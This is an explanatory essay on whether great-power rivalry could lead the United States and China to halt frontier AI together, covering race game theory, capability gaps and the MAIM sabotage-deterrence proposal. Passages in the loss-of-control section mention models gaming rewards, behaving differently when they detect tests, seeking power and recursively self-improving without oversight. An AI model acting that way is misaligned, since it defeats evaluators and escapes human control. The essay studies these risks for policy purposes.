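# Could great-power rivalry lead the United States and China to halt frontier AI together?

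## The AI race and the idea of a mutual halt

The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Most of these systems come from private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. Politicians in Washington commonly describe the relationship as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. President Donald Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes both as signs of how far the idea of a race has spread.

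People who see a race usually conclude that neither country can risk stopping. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made this case against a proposed ban on the most advanced AI. It noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). The institute warned that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

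Some writers start from the same rivalry and reach the opposite conclusion. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote the institute's warning in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* but argue that stopping can serve a state's own interest if its leaders fear uncontrolled AI enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that two governments can have selfish reasons to stop together. Each would only have to prefer a world in which both stop to one in which both race, and could do so while putting its own nation ahead of humanity.

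### What would stop, and how

In a mutual halt, the United States and China would both stop building more capable frontier AI, either by explicit agreement or tacitly. The halt would apply to training, in which developers run large amounts of data through a model and adjust its internal parameters, or weights, until it performs better. Existing models could stay in use, so a bank that relies on today's systems could keep using them.

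Proposals differ in how capable they would let AI become. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that asked developers to spend six months without training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 asked for a prohibition on superintelligence alone, lasting until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. Under such a ban, companies could keep improving their models up to some line short of superintelligence. That line would be hard to draw because researchers have no agreed definition of superintelligence, as Roussel and colleagues note. A halt at the level of today's best models avoids that problem, but both countries would have to give up more. Katzke and Futerman want only the race to superintelligence to stop, and they expect the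 United States could still pursue a general technological advantage over China.

How a halt comes about matters as much as its scope. In a unilateral pause, one country stops, usually until a set date, without any promise from its rival. A treaty commits both countries and needs verification, a way for each to check that the other is complying. In a tacit standoff, there is no written agreement or inspection, and each government holds back because it expects the other to respond to any advance, perhaps by racing, or perhaps by attacking the project, as in the mutual sabotage proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The American Enterprise Institute's warning is a strong objection to a unilateral pause but a much weaker one to a halt that also binds China, where the doubt is whether China would comply.

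### Defeat and loss of control

Governments have two main reasons to fear advanced AI. One is that a rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate or disarm other states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this fear prominent in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, where he predicted that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over states without it.

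The usual account of how this could happen begins with AI systems that do AI research. Each generation helps to build a better one, progress speeds up, and a lead of a few months becomes a very large gap in capability. The leading state then uses its systems to break its rival's nuclear deterrent. Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the action would benefit it. For example, Katzke and Futerman write that the United States might win an all-out war with China but will not start one, because it could lose a major city. The threat works only while some of the defender's weapons would survive a first strike. Rendall and colleagues describe the worry that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile.

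In Katzke and Futerman's analysis, superintelligence would give its first owner such an advantage only if two conditions hold. The jump in military capability must be sudden, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere with the project before it succeeded. The jump must also undermine nuclear retaliation. Neither condition is certain. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. They also cite other analysts who expect spies to erase any lead. But governments could still be quicker to attack in a crisis if they believed, even mistakenly, that a first strike was coming.

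The other fear is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot regain it. Developers train models partly by rewarding measurable stand-ins for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A model's good behaviour in training is also weak evidence of its goals, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Frontier models can frequently detect that they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they do. A very capable system with the wrong goal could harm people without malice, as a side effect of seeking resources and trying to survive, since both help with almost any goal. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043.

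Defeat harms the loser and benefits the winner, but loss of control harms everyone, including the state that built the system. Roussel and colleagues therefore treat loss of control as a "public cost" that threatens developer and rival alike. A government cannot escape this danger by winning the race. Stopping alone would not be enough either, because the rival could still lose control of its own system. Anyone who takes the danger seriously therefore has a direct interest in the other side's restraint, and the selfish case for a mutual halt depends on that interest.

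Mistrust works against that interest through the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make its rival less safe. The rival responds in kind, and both can end up worse off. Rendall and colleagues see this danger now. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence but think it may feel compelled to start if American talk of a race takes hold.

### Two games, one different preference

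Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a compact way to compare these arguments. Suppose each government either halts or races, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. In the tables below, higher numbers mean better outcomes, and the American payoff comes first.

Advocates of racing usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race.

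| Prisoner's dilemma | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China halts, the United States gets 10 by halting and 12 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by halting and 1 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 10 if both halted. Mutual racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Promises to halt do not help, because each side would do better by breaking them.

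Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt after a story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In a trust dilemma each side prefers to halt if the other halts, but to race if the other races. With their numbers, the table becomes:

| Trust dilemma | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
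| **US halts** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the payoff for racing while the other country halts has changed, from 12 to 2. The United States now prefers to halt if China halts, since 10 is more than 2, but still prefers to race if China races, since 1 is more than 0. The game has two Nash equilibria, a mutual halt and a mutual race. Both governments prefer the mutual halt, but doubt about each other could keep them from it.

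The more attractive a solitary win looks, the more assurance a government needs that its rival will halt too. To illustrate, let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China halting. Halting then has an expected payoff of 10*p*, and racing has 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so halting is the better choice once *p* exceeds one in nine. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but *p* would have to exceed one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, no level of confidence is enough, because racing always has the higher payoff.

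The two games differ only in whether a state would rather race past a rival that has halted or halt alongside it. The payoff for racing alone might be 12 to someone who expects the winner to control its AI and enjoy its dominance, but 2 to someone who expects a lone racer to lose control of its system or provoke a war on the way. The tables cannot settle this disagreement about what would happen, and researchers have used formal models with more variables to study how large the danger must be to change the game.

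Both tables also have only two players and a single round, though an actual halt would have to last for years. Roussel and colleagues defend the limit to two players by arguing that so much of the necessary computing infrastructure and talent is concentrated in so few places. The tables also treat the two countries as equals, which they are not.

### How close the two countries are

Outsiders cannot directly measure the gap between American and Chinese AI because companies keep some of their strongest models private. Most published estimates instead compare the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best closed models available to the public. This comparison is a rough guide to the national gap because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

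*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models' scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic led Moonshot by about three months on this index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's model, had 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released its model's weights on 4 November. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

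One release can change the rankings considerably. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a related index when it was released in October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). That put it ahead of flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all at 53, and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Averages are steadier, and the research group Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January.

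American government testers have found somewhat larger gaps. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model, released in June, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test built by CAISI. Scores on public tests may therefore make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are.

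Cyberattack skills deserve separate attention because they have military uses. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, so the gap may have stopped shrinking.

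A test of the earlier Kimi K3 gives some idea of what these months mean in practice. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how models performed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

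Restricted access to chips could widen the lead again. In November the US Commerce Department introduced a new rule, and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that Chinese flagship models were being delayed by limits on the use of overseas data centres and new barriers to distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

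On these figures, the American lead in public models is between three and eight months. Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to make its systems safe, but a six-month pause might erase a lead this small. China has reason to worry about losing, but the gap is narrow enough that it can still hope to win.

Writers on this rivalry take three main positions on a mutual halt. Some hold that racing is self-defeating, because an AI powerful enough to be worth racing for would also be powerful enough to start a war or escape control, and that the rivals should therefore stop together. Others expect threats of sabotage to hold back any state that tries to gain a decisive lead, with or without a treaty. Still others think rivalry makes racing inevitable, since neither government can be sure the other has stopped and each fears being the only one to stop.

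## The view that racing defeats itself, so rivals should stop together

Katzke and Futerman argue for a mutual halt on the grounds that, if the usual reasons for racing are correct, a race is too dangerous to be worth entering. They start from premises that advocates of racing already accept, and do not try to prove that superintelligence is close or that it would be as powerful as some people expect.

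Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. They also assume that governments are rational, understand what is at stake and care most about their own survival. Scholars of international relations call this last idea defensive realism, the view that states arm mainly to protect themselves rather than to expand. The case for racing needs both assumptions, because a government that did not understand superintelligence would have no reason to race for it.

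### From the premises to the dangers

Suppose the United States starts a project to build superintelligence, and China's leaders accept both premises. They would expect the project to end their ability to deter an American attack. Once it succeeded they could no longer respond, so they would have to act before then or accept permanent subordination. Katzke and Futerman think China might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, in the possibly mistaken hope that the war would stay limited. They do not expect an all-out nuclear strike, because it would be suicidal.

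Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could escape this danger and find a problem with each. China might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its work, but a project of this size would be hard to conceal from anyone watching energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the United States had no time to spare for making its system safe.

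Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can steal a model's weights, the United States spends money on a lead it cannot keep, but if American security is good enough to stop them, China has more reason to attack.

A project that avoided war could still end in loss of control over the AI. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it would be both worse and more likely if the first premise is true. A system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat the state that owned it. An advantage that large would probably require sudden progress, which would leave engineers little time to check whether the methods that controlled one generation of AI still worked on the next.

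Some advocates of speed reply that safety researchers need the most capable models, to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) counter in *Against racing to AGI* that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it, so they can expect to learn less about safety at every level of capability. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose much of their value in a race, because a developer that finds a danger may feel unable to stop.

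The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that winning could destroy the liberal democracy Americans were racing to protect, even if the United States avoids war and keeps control of the system. The few people in charge of it, whether in a company or a government agency, would command something stronger than any army, including America's, so Congress and the courts would be unable to make them obey.

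This danger gives the two governments unequal reasons to stop. Katzke and Futerman develop it mainly for the United States. The Chinese Communist Party already governs without competitive elections, so it has less to lose, though its leaders might fear that whoever ran the project would turn on them. Officials who expected to be among the few in charge might even welcome it. War and loss of control are better reasons for a mutual halt because they threaten both countries, whatever their form of government.

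*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the paper, presents the dangers as three barriers that a state must pass one after another. If a state had a 70% chance of passing each barrier, it would have only about a 34% chance of passing all three. A state that races alone faces these barriers too, so Katzke and Futerman rate a solitary win far below a mutual halt and describe the situation as a trust dilemma.

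### Would a rival really go to war?

Rendall and colleagues also warn of war and loss of control, and add that the United States could lose the race. They describe several ways war could start without an attack on an AI project. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no reliable way to measure AI, so each side might believe it would win a war. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. A weaker state falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

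They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would start a preventive war, meaning an attack on a rival before it grows too strong. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a project, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also turn the existing dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war.

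These doubts show how much the argument depends on governments being well informed. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction will neither bomb a data centre nor sign a treaty to prevent it. The danger of war becomes a strong reason to stop only after both governments take superintelligence seriously, and by then one of them may be close to building it.

Rendall and colleagues also reject Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and use part of the lead to work on safety. The plan assumes that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. It also assumes that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety, but they see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about it.

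Yet they do not recommend a halt. As algorithms improve, developers will need less computing power to reach a given capability, and eventually someone could build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions could hold for that long. They would prefer that the two countries work together on safety research and share the results. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stray Soviet launch would have harmed Americans too. The United States and China each have a similar interest in the other keeping control of its AI.

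Their objection applies more to a permanent ban than to a halt of a few years, which could still give safety researchers valuable time. But it means someone can agree about every danger of racing and still prefer careful development to a halt.

### Would the winner dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the first premise. They think the size of a country's lead may matter more than the level its AI has reached, whereas advocates of racing often write as if some level of AI would defeat everything below it. For example, a country whose AI had reached level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29.

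They see several obstacles to opening such a gap. Leading developers cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means resisting the most determined state attacks. A follower could also sabotage the leader's data centres. And military power depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which factories would still have to produce.

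If AI systems rapidly built better ones, the leader might overcome these obstacles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such progress would also make loss of control more likely. A government that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage, however capable the AI is.

If they are right, winning the race is worth less. But a rival's victory is also less frightening, as they acknowledge, because the losers might catch up and could resist together in the meantime. A government with less to fear from losing has less reason to race in self-defence, but it also feels less pressure to agree to a mutual halt. Without the prospect of domination, neither country has much reason to start a war over AI, and each has less reason to accept intrusive inspections in order to stop the other. The danger of losing control of AI depends least on the first premise, because an AI system could do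 enormous harm without being able to defeat every army.

The following table combines the payoff tables that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to set out their reasoning. Each row shows a country's payoff in each of the four possible outcomes. The numbers indicate only the order of preference.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
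| Racing advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas, so making a mutual race worse does not by itself change the type of game. In the third row, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but better by racing if its rival races, so racing is still never the worse choice. The trust dilemma appears only in the last row, where cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

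Their conclusion therefore depends on how much the two countries would gain by cooperating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "cooperation" to cover joint safety research and mandatory testing as well as an agreement not to build, so the last row covers more than a halt.

The second row lowers the payoff only when both countries race, but a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI. If that danger brought the value of racing alone below 3, the game would become a trust dilemma even without added gains from cooperation. Katzke and Futerman make this argument. It is a firmer defense of a halt than the argument from gains from cooperation, because it relies on the danger of the technology and not on how well two rivals would work together.

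### Why a close contest might favour a truce

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1, and many Americans concluded that their country should race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) drew the opposite lesson in their Lawfare article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably run if the opponent still has ten miles to go, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race if they can.

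The argument compares the expected value of racing with that of a truce. Suppose a truce is worth 0, winning the race 1 and losing it −3. Racing is then worthwhile only for a country with more than a 75% chance of winning. Two evenly matched countries cannot both have such a chance, so if they judge their prospects correctly, at least one should prefer the truce.

Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that a small lead in AI might help a country gain a larger one, making each further step ahead worth more than the last. The leader should then race harder. They answer that when two countries are nearly tied, where each step ahead is worth least, an extra investment gains little and the rival can match it. This reply works only if the rival notices the investment in time. A country that expected a small secret lead to grow quickly would still be tempted to race.

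The argument also implies that the leader and the follower have different interests. The best public American models are three to eight months ahead of China's, a gap that looks small enough for a truce to appeal to both countries. But by the same logic, the United States has less reason to stop if its lead grows, and its chip controls are meant to widen that lead. The controls might make China keener on a truce and the United States less willing to agree to one.

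### A joint laboratory in place of a halt

Goldstein and Salib want to end the race without stopping AI development. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they call AI disarmament a "nonstarter". A country that gives up advanced AI loses the medicines, inventions and economic growth that the AI might have produced, whereas a country that gives up nuclear weapons can spend the money on schools or hospitals.

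Unlike missiles, AI models can be copied at almost no cost, so the leading country could share its best model with its rival and still use it. Doing so would end the race at once, but the leader might share an inferior model and keep the best one secret.

Goldstein and Salib propose merging leading American and Chinese developers, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a joint laboratory. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it, to give it the best researchers and the most computing power in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a country would gain little from having the same model as its rival if the rival could run 10,000 times as many copies.

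The joint laboratory addresses the fear of defeat better than the fear of losing control. Its researchers would have less reason to rush, but they would still be building the most powerful AI they could. That would do little to reassure anyone who doubts that people can control superintelligence, however slowly it is developed. Cheating would also remain a problem, because the laboratory protects both countries only while it is the best in the world, and either government could secretly try to surpass it.

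The objection to disarmament is weaker against the narrow halt that Katzke and Futerman want than against a broader one, because no economy yet depends on superintelligence. But the steps towards superintelligence would probably produce other valuable systems, and both countries would have to give those up.

### Who would stop first?

A government can prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race and still have no reason to stop first. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. It considers that outcome as bad as losing control of its own system, whether China dominates the United States or loses control. A government that cares only about survival compares 10% with 20% and goes ahead. It would hold back only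 if something reduced the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same difficulty in a more general model from the research organisation RAND. Two countries choose between a cautious pace and an accelerated one. Neither can stop, because the model assumes that one of them will eventually succeed. Whether mutual caution is stable depends on the payoffs, but in every game they analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to do so. In their basic model, if either country accelerates, both face the full danger, so a country that slows down alone reduces its chance of being first without becoming any safer.

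Fear of war may do less to bring about a halt than Katzke and Futerman suppose. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a model in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, since a state that fears an attack has a reason to strike first. Cooperation can become possible once Root adds growing shared dangers, such as misuse and AI with the wrong goals. On this account, the risk of losing control of AI is a better basis for a halt than fear of the other country.

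Stopping first would make sense in some circumstances, such as when a second project might add a danger of its own. The basic model in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. In the comments, its author adds that if the loser's AI could cause one too, and the chance of catastrophe were high enough, a country would do better to pause regardless of what its rival did. This argument, like the one made by Roussel and colleagues, depends on whether leaders fear uncontrolled AI that much.

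A government might also stop first to influence its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no rival is certain to race, and they take no position on what a country should do if one were. Racing can persuade the other side that it must race too, and restraint makes that less likely.

Under the trust dilemma's payoffs, this could work if the countries moved in turn. If the United States halts and China can see that it has, China gets 10 by halting and 2 by racing, so it halts, and the United States also gets 10. If the United States races instead, China does better to race as well, and each gets 1. The United States therefore does better by halting first.

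If the United States stopped first, Chinese leaders might keep racing because they valued winning alone at 12, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the United States would get 0. With these numbers, stopping first is worthwhile if the chance that China would follow is above one in ten. But 0 understates how bad the prospect of domination by a rival is. If the score were −20, the chance would have to exceed 70%. The United States would risk less with a brief halt that it could quickly reverse.

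Katzke and Futerman suggest that one country promise to halt if the other does. They concede that no realistic promise can bind a state that believes its survival is at stake, so each side would also need to see what the other was doing. In the AI Frontiers version of their argument, they recommend talks between officials and technical experts, and urge Trump to bring China into negotiations by opposing any attempt to build superintelligence, at home or abroad. A conditional offer would let Washington open those talks without halting first.

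## The view that threats of sabotage can hold rivals back

A government that halts first may fear that its rival will keep going and win. It would have less to fear if it could disable the rival's project before the project succeeded. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build on this possibility a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project first.

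### How the threat would work

A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence is in danger whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains, the state therefore has good reason to threaten or carry out preventive sabotage, which means damaging the rival's AI project before it yields a decisive strategic advantage. The rival can foresee this and holds back, because it would otherwise be spending billions of dollars on a project that would probably fail and might start a war.

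*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which the same team published in TIME the week their paper came out, gives an example. If Chinese developers came close to superintelligence first, the United States might threaten cyberattacks on their data centres, whether or not Beijing could control what it was building. China would have the same reason to threaten American data centres if American companies were ahead. So would Russia, which has little chance of building superintelligence first but could still try to stop others. A state can therefore take part in this kind of deterrence without being competitive in AI.

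Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own instead of helping human researchers. They argue that a recursion is the most plausible path to dominance through AI. It could also lead to loss of control, because the systems would design their successors with very little human oversight, so even the builder's allies might want to stop it.

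A threat of sabotage could change a government's choice in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, racing alone is worth 12, a mutual halt 10, a mutual race 1, and holding back while the rival races 0. Suppose that a country that holds back has a 50% chance of disabling a lone racer's project in time. Suppose also that successful sabotage leaves each country with 5, because neither dominates but both suffer from the confrontation. The lone racer can then expect 8.5, halfway between 12 and 5, and the other country can expect 2.5 instead of 0.

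| Prisoner's dilemma with sabotage | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 2.5, 8.5 |
| **US races** | 8.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Holding back is now the better choice whether the other country also holds back (10 against 8.5) or races ahead (2.5 against 1). With these numbers, this holds as long as sabotage has more than a two-in-seven chance of success. The threat of sabotage makes a solitary win less likely. It also makes holding back alone less dangerous, which a promise to halt cannot do.

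The example leaves out the sabotage that two racing countries might inflict on each other. It also assumes that the saboteur prefers the aftermath of sabotage, worth 5, to its rival's victory, worth 0. If sabotage seemed likely to end in nuclear war, the aftermath could be worse than defeat, and the rival might not believe the threat.

The threatened actions form an escalation ladder of increasingly severe steps. A state might begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the builder another chance to back down, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A ladder also lets a saboteur who is unsure how well the milder measures will work try them before anything more dangerous.

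Most steps on the ladder are deterrence by denial, which discourages an action by making it likely to fail. The threat of wider hostilities is deterrence by punishment, which discourages an action by threatening harm that would outweigh the gains even if it succeeds. Strategists often consider denial more stable, but it may not deter anyone unless failure is close to certain, because a project that sabotage can only delay might still be worth starting if success could bring world domination.

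### A default as well as a proposal

Hendrycks and his co-authors offer MAIM partly as a description of the situation the leading AI powers are already in. They argue that frontier AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and that rivals have strong reasons to sabotage them, so MAIM holds even without a treaty or an announced doctrine.

Hendrycks and Khoja support the claim with facts about how companies build AI. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Companies could fix some of these weaknesses, but the work would take time and make them less competitive.

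Governments also have agencies whose job is to exploit such weaknesses. Spies take an interest in a rival's most important technology even without a theory of superintelligence, and military cyber units prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. Hendrycks and Khoja make this argument in reply to critics who doubt that leaders would have the foresight to act.

These facts show that a state could sabotage its rival's AI. Deterrence also requires the rival to expect the attack and change its plans because of it. The TIME article is more cautious than the paper here, predicting that MAIM "will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. In April 2025, MIRI asked why neither country was yet using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, apart from American export controls. Writers also disagree about how likely a state is to take such a step. *Demonstrating Restraint*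 (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme among those who have assessed the risk of preventive conflict over AI.

If attempts to build superintelligence will provoke sabotage by default, a government cannot avoid the danger by rejecting MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that many complaints about MAIM, such as the risk that poor intelligence leads to a mistaken attack, are really complaints about the race to superintelligence. They recommend rules and habits to make the resulting standoff less volatile.

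### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, neither side can gain by launching a nuclear attack first because the other would retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has finished the weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and they object to critics who judge it by the standards that retaliation must meet.

A country would have to carry out its threat early, because sabotage may no longer work once its rival has superintelligence. It has a limited response window in which to detect a dangerous advance and act before that advance becomes decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to act. If it took only days or weeks, as some critics think possible, governments would have to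 intervene earlier.

MAIM also demands better information than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear attack is obvious, but the decisive advance in an AI project could happen inside a data centre that looks unchanged from outside. A government that cannot see what its rival is doing might attack too late, or attack a harmless project out of fear, so good espionage can make both countries safer. However, the prospect of losing a project can deter its builder even if the saboteur would remain anonymous.

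Governments also need some idea of what would provoke an attack. AI takes over research gradually, so the trigger is harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion itself as a red line that triggers a response when a state crosses it, for example by having a huge fleet of AI systems engineer the next generation without human help. They do not think the line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals still seem reluctant to test the threat. But a threat to attack any country that builds "AGI" would be too vague to give a rival much guidance, because people disagree about what the term means.

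Nuclear deterrence and MAIM also require different things to remain vulnerable. Nuclear deterrence is most stable when each country's weapons can survive an attack but its cities cannot. In MAIM, the AI project takes the place of the weapon but has to stay vulnerable, because a country with invulnerable data centres could build superintelligence without fear of interference.

### Measures to keep the standoff stable

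Hendrycks and colleagues therefore ask governments not to harden AI facilities against sabotage. If one country started hardening its facilities, its rivals might conclude that it was preparing a bid for dominance and attack while they still could. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a builder who insisted on hardening its project, and refused to negotiate or allow inspections, would at least reveal its intentions.

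Proponents of this view also want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate. A country that knows how its rival would respond is less likely to miscalculate by letting AI systems improve themselves without human researchers, and less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war. Proponents also want companies to build data centres far from cities, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to widen the conflict.

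Other measures would give rivals more information about each other's projects. Governments could open their projects to inspection, perhaps using AI systems to examine data centres, and could verify the location of advanced chips. They would also need to stop chip smuggling, because a rival cannot monitor or threaten a project it does not know about. The most cooperative measure the paper suggests is a joint off-switch, which would let countries shut down AI projects together.

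Either government can take some of these steps alone, such as choosing a remote site for a data centre or publishing its red lines. Inspections and joint off-switches require an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that, while the minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, the more stable ones include verification and enforcement. The safest version of MAIM therefore looks a good deal like arms control.

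The advice against hardening is difficult to combine with the rest of the plan. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want companies to guard model weights like classified intelligence, so that terrorists cannot steal them. But security that keeps out terrorists could also make it harder for China to see what American companies are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists as an open question whether strong security could do harm by reducing international visibility. Inspections could give a rival the information it now gets from spies, but only if both governments agreed to them.

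### Whether MAIM is an argument for a halt

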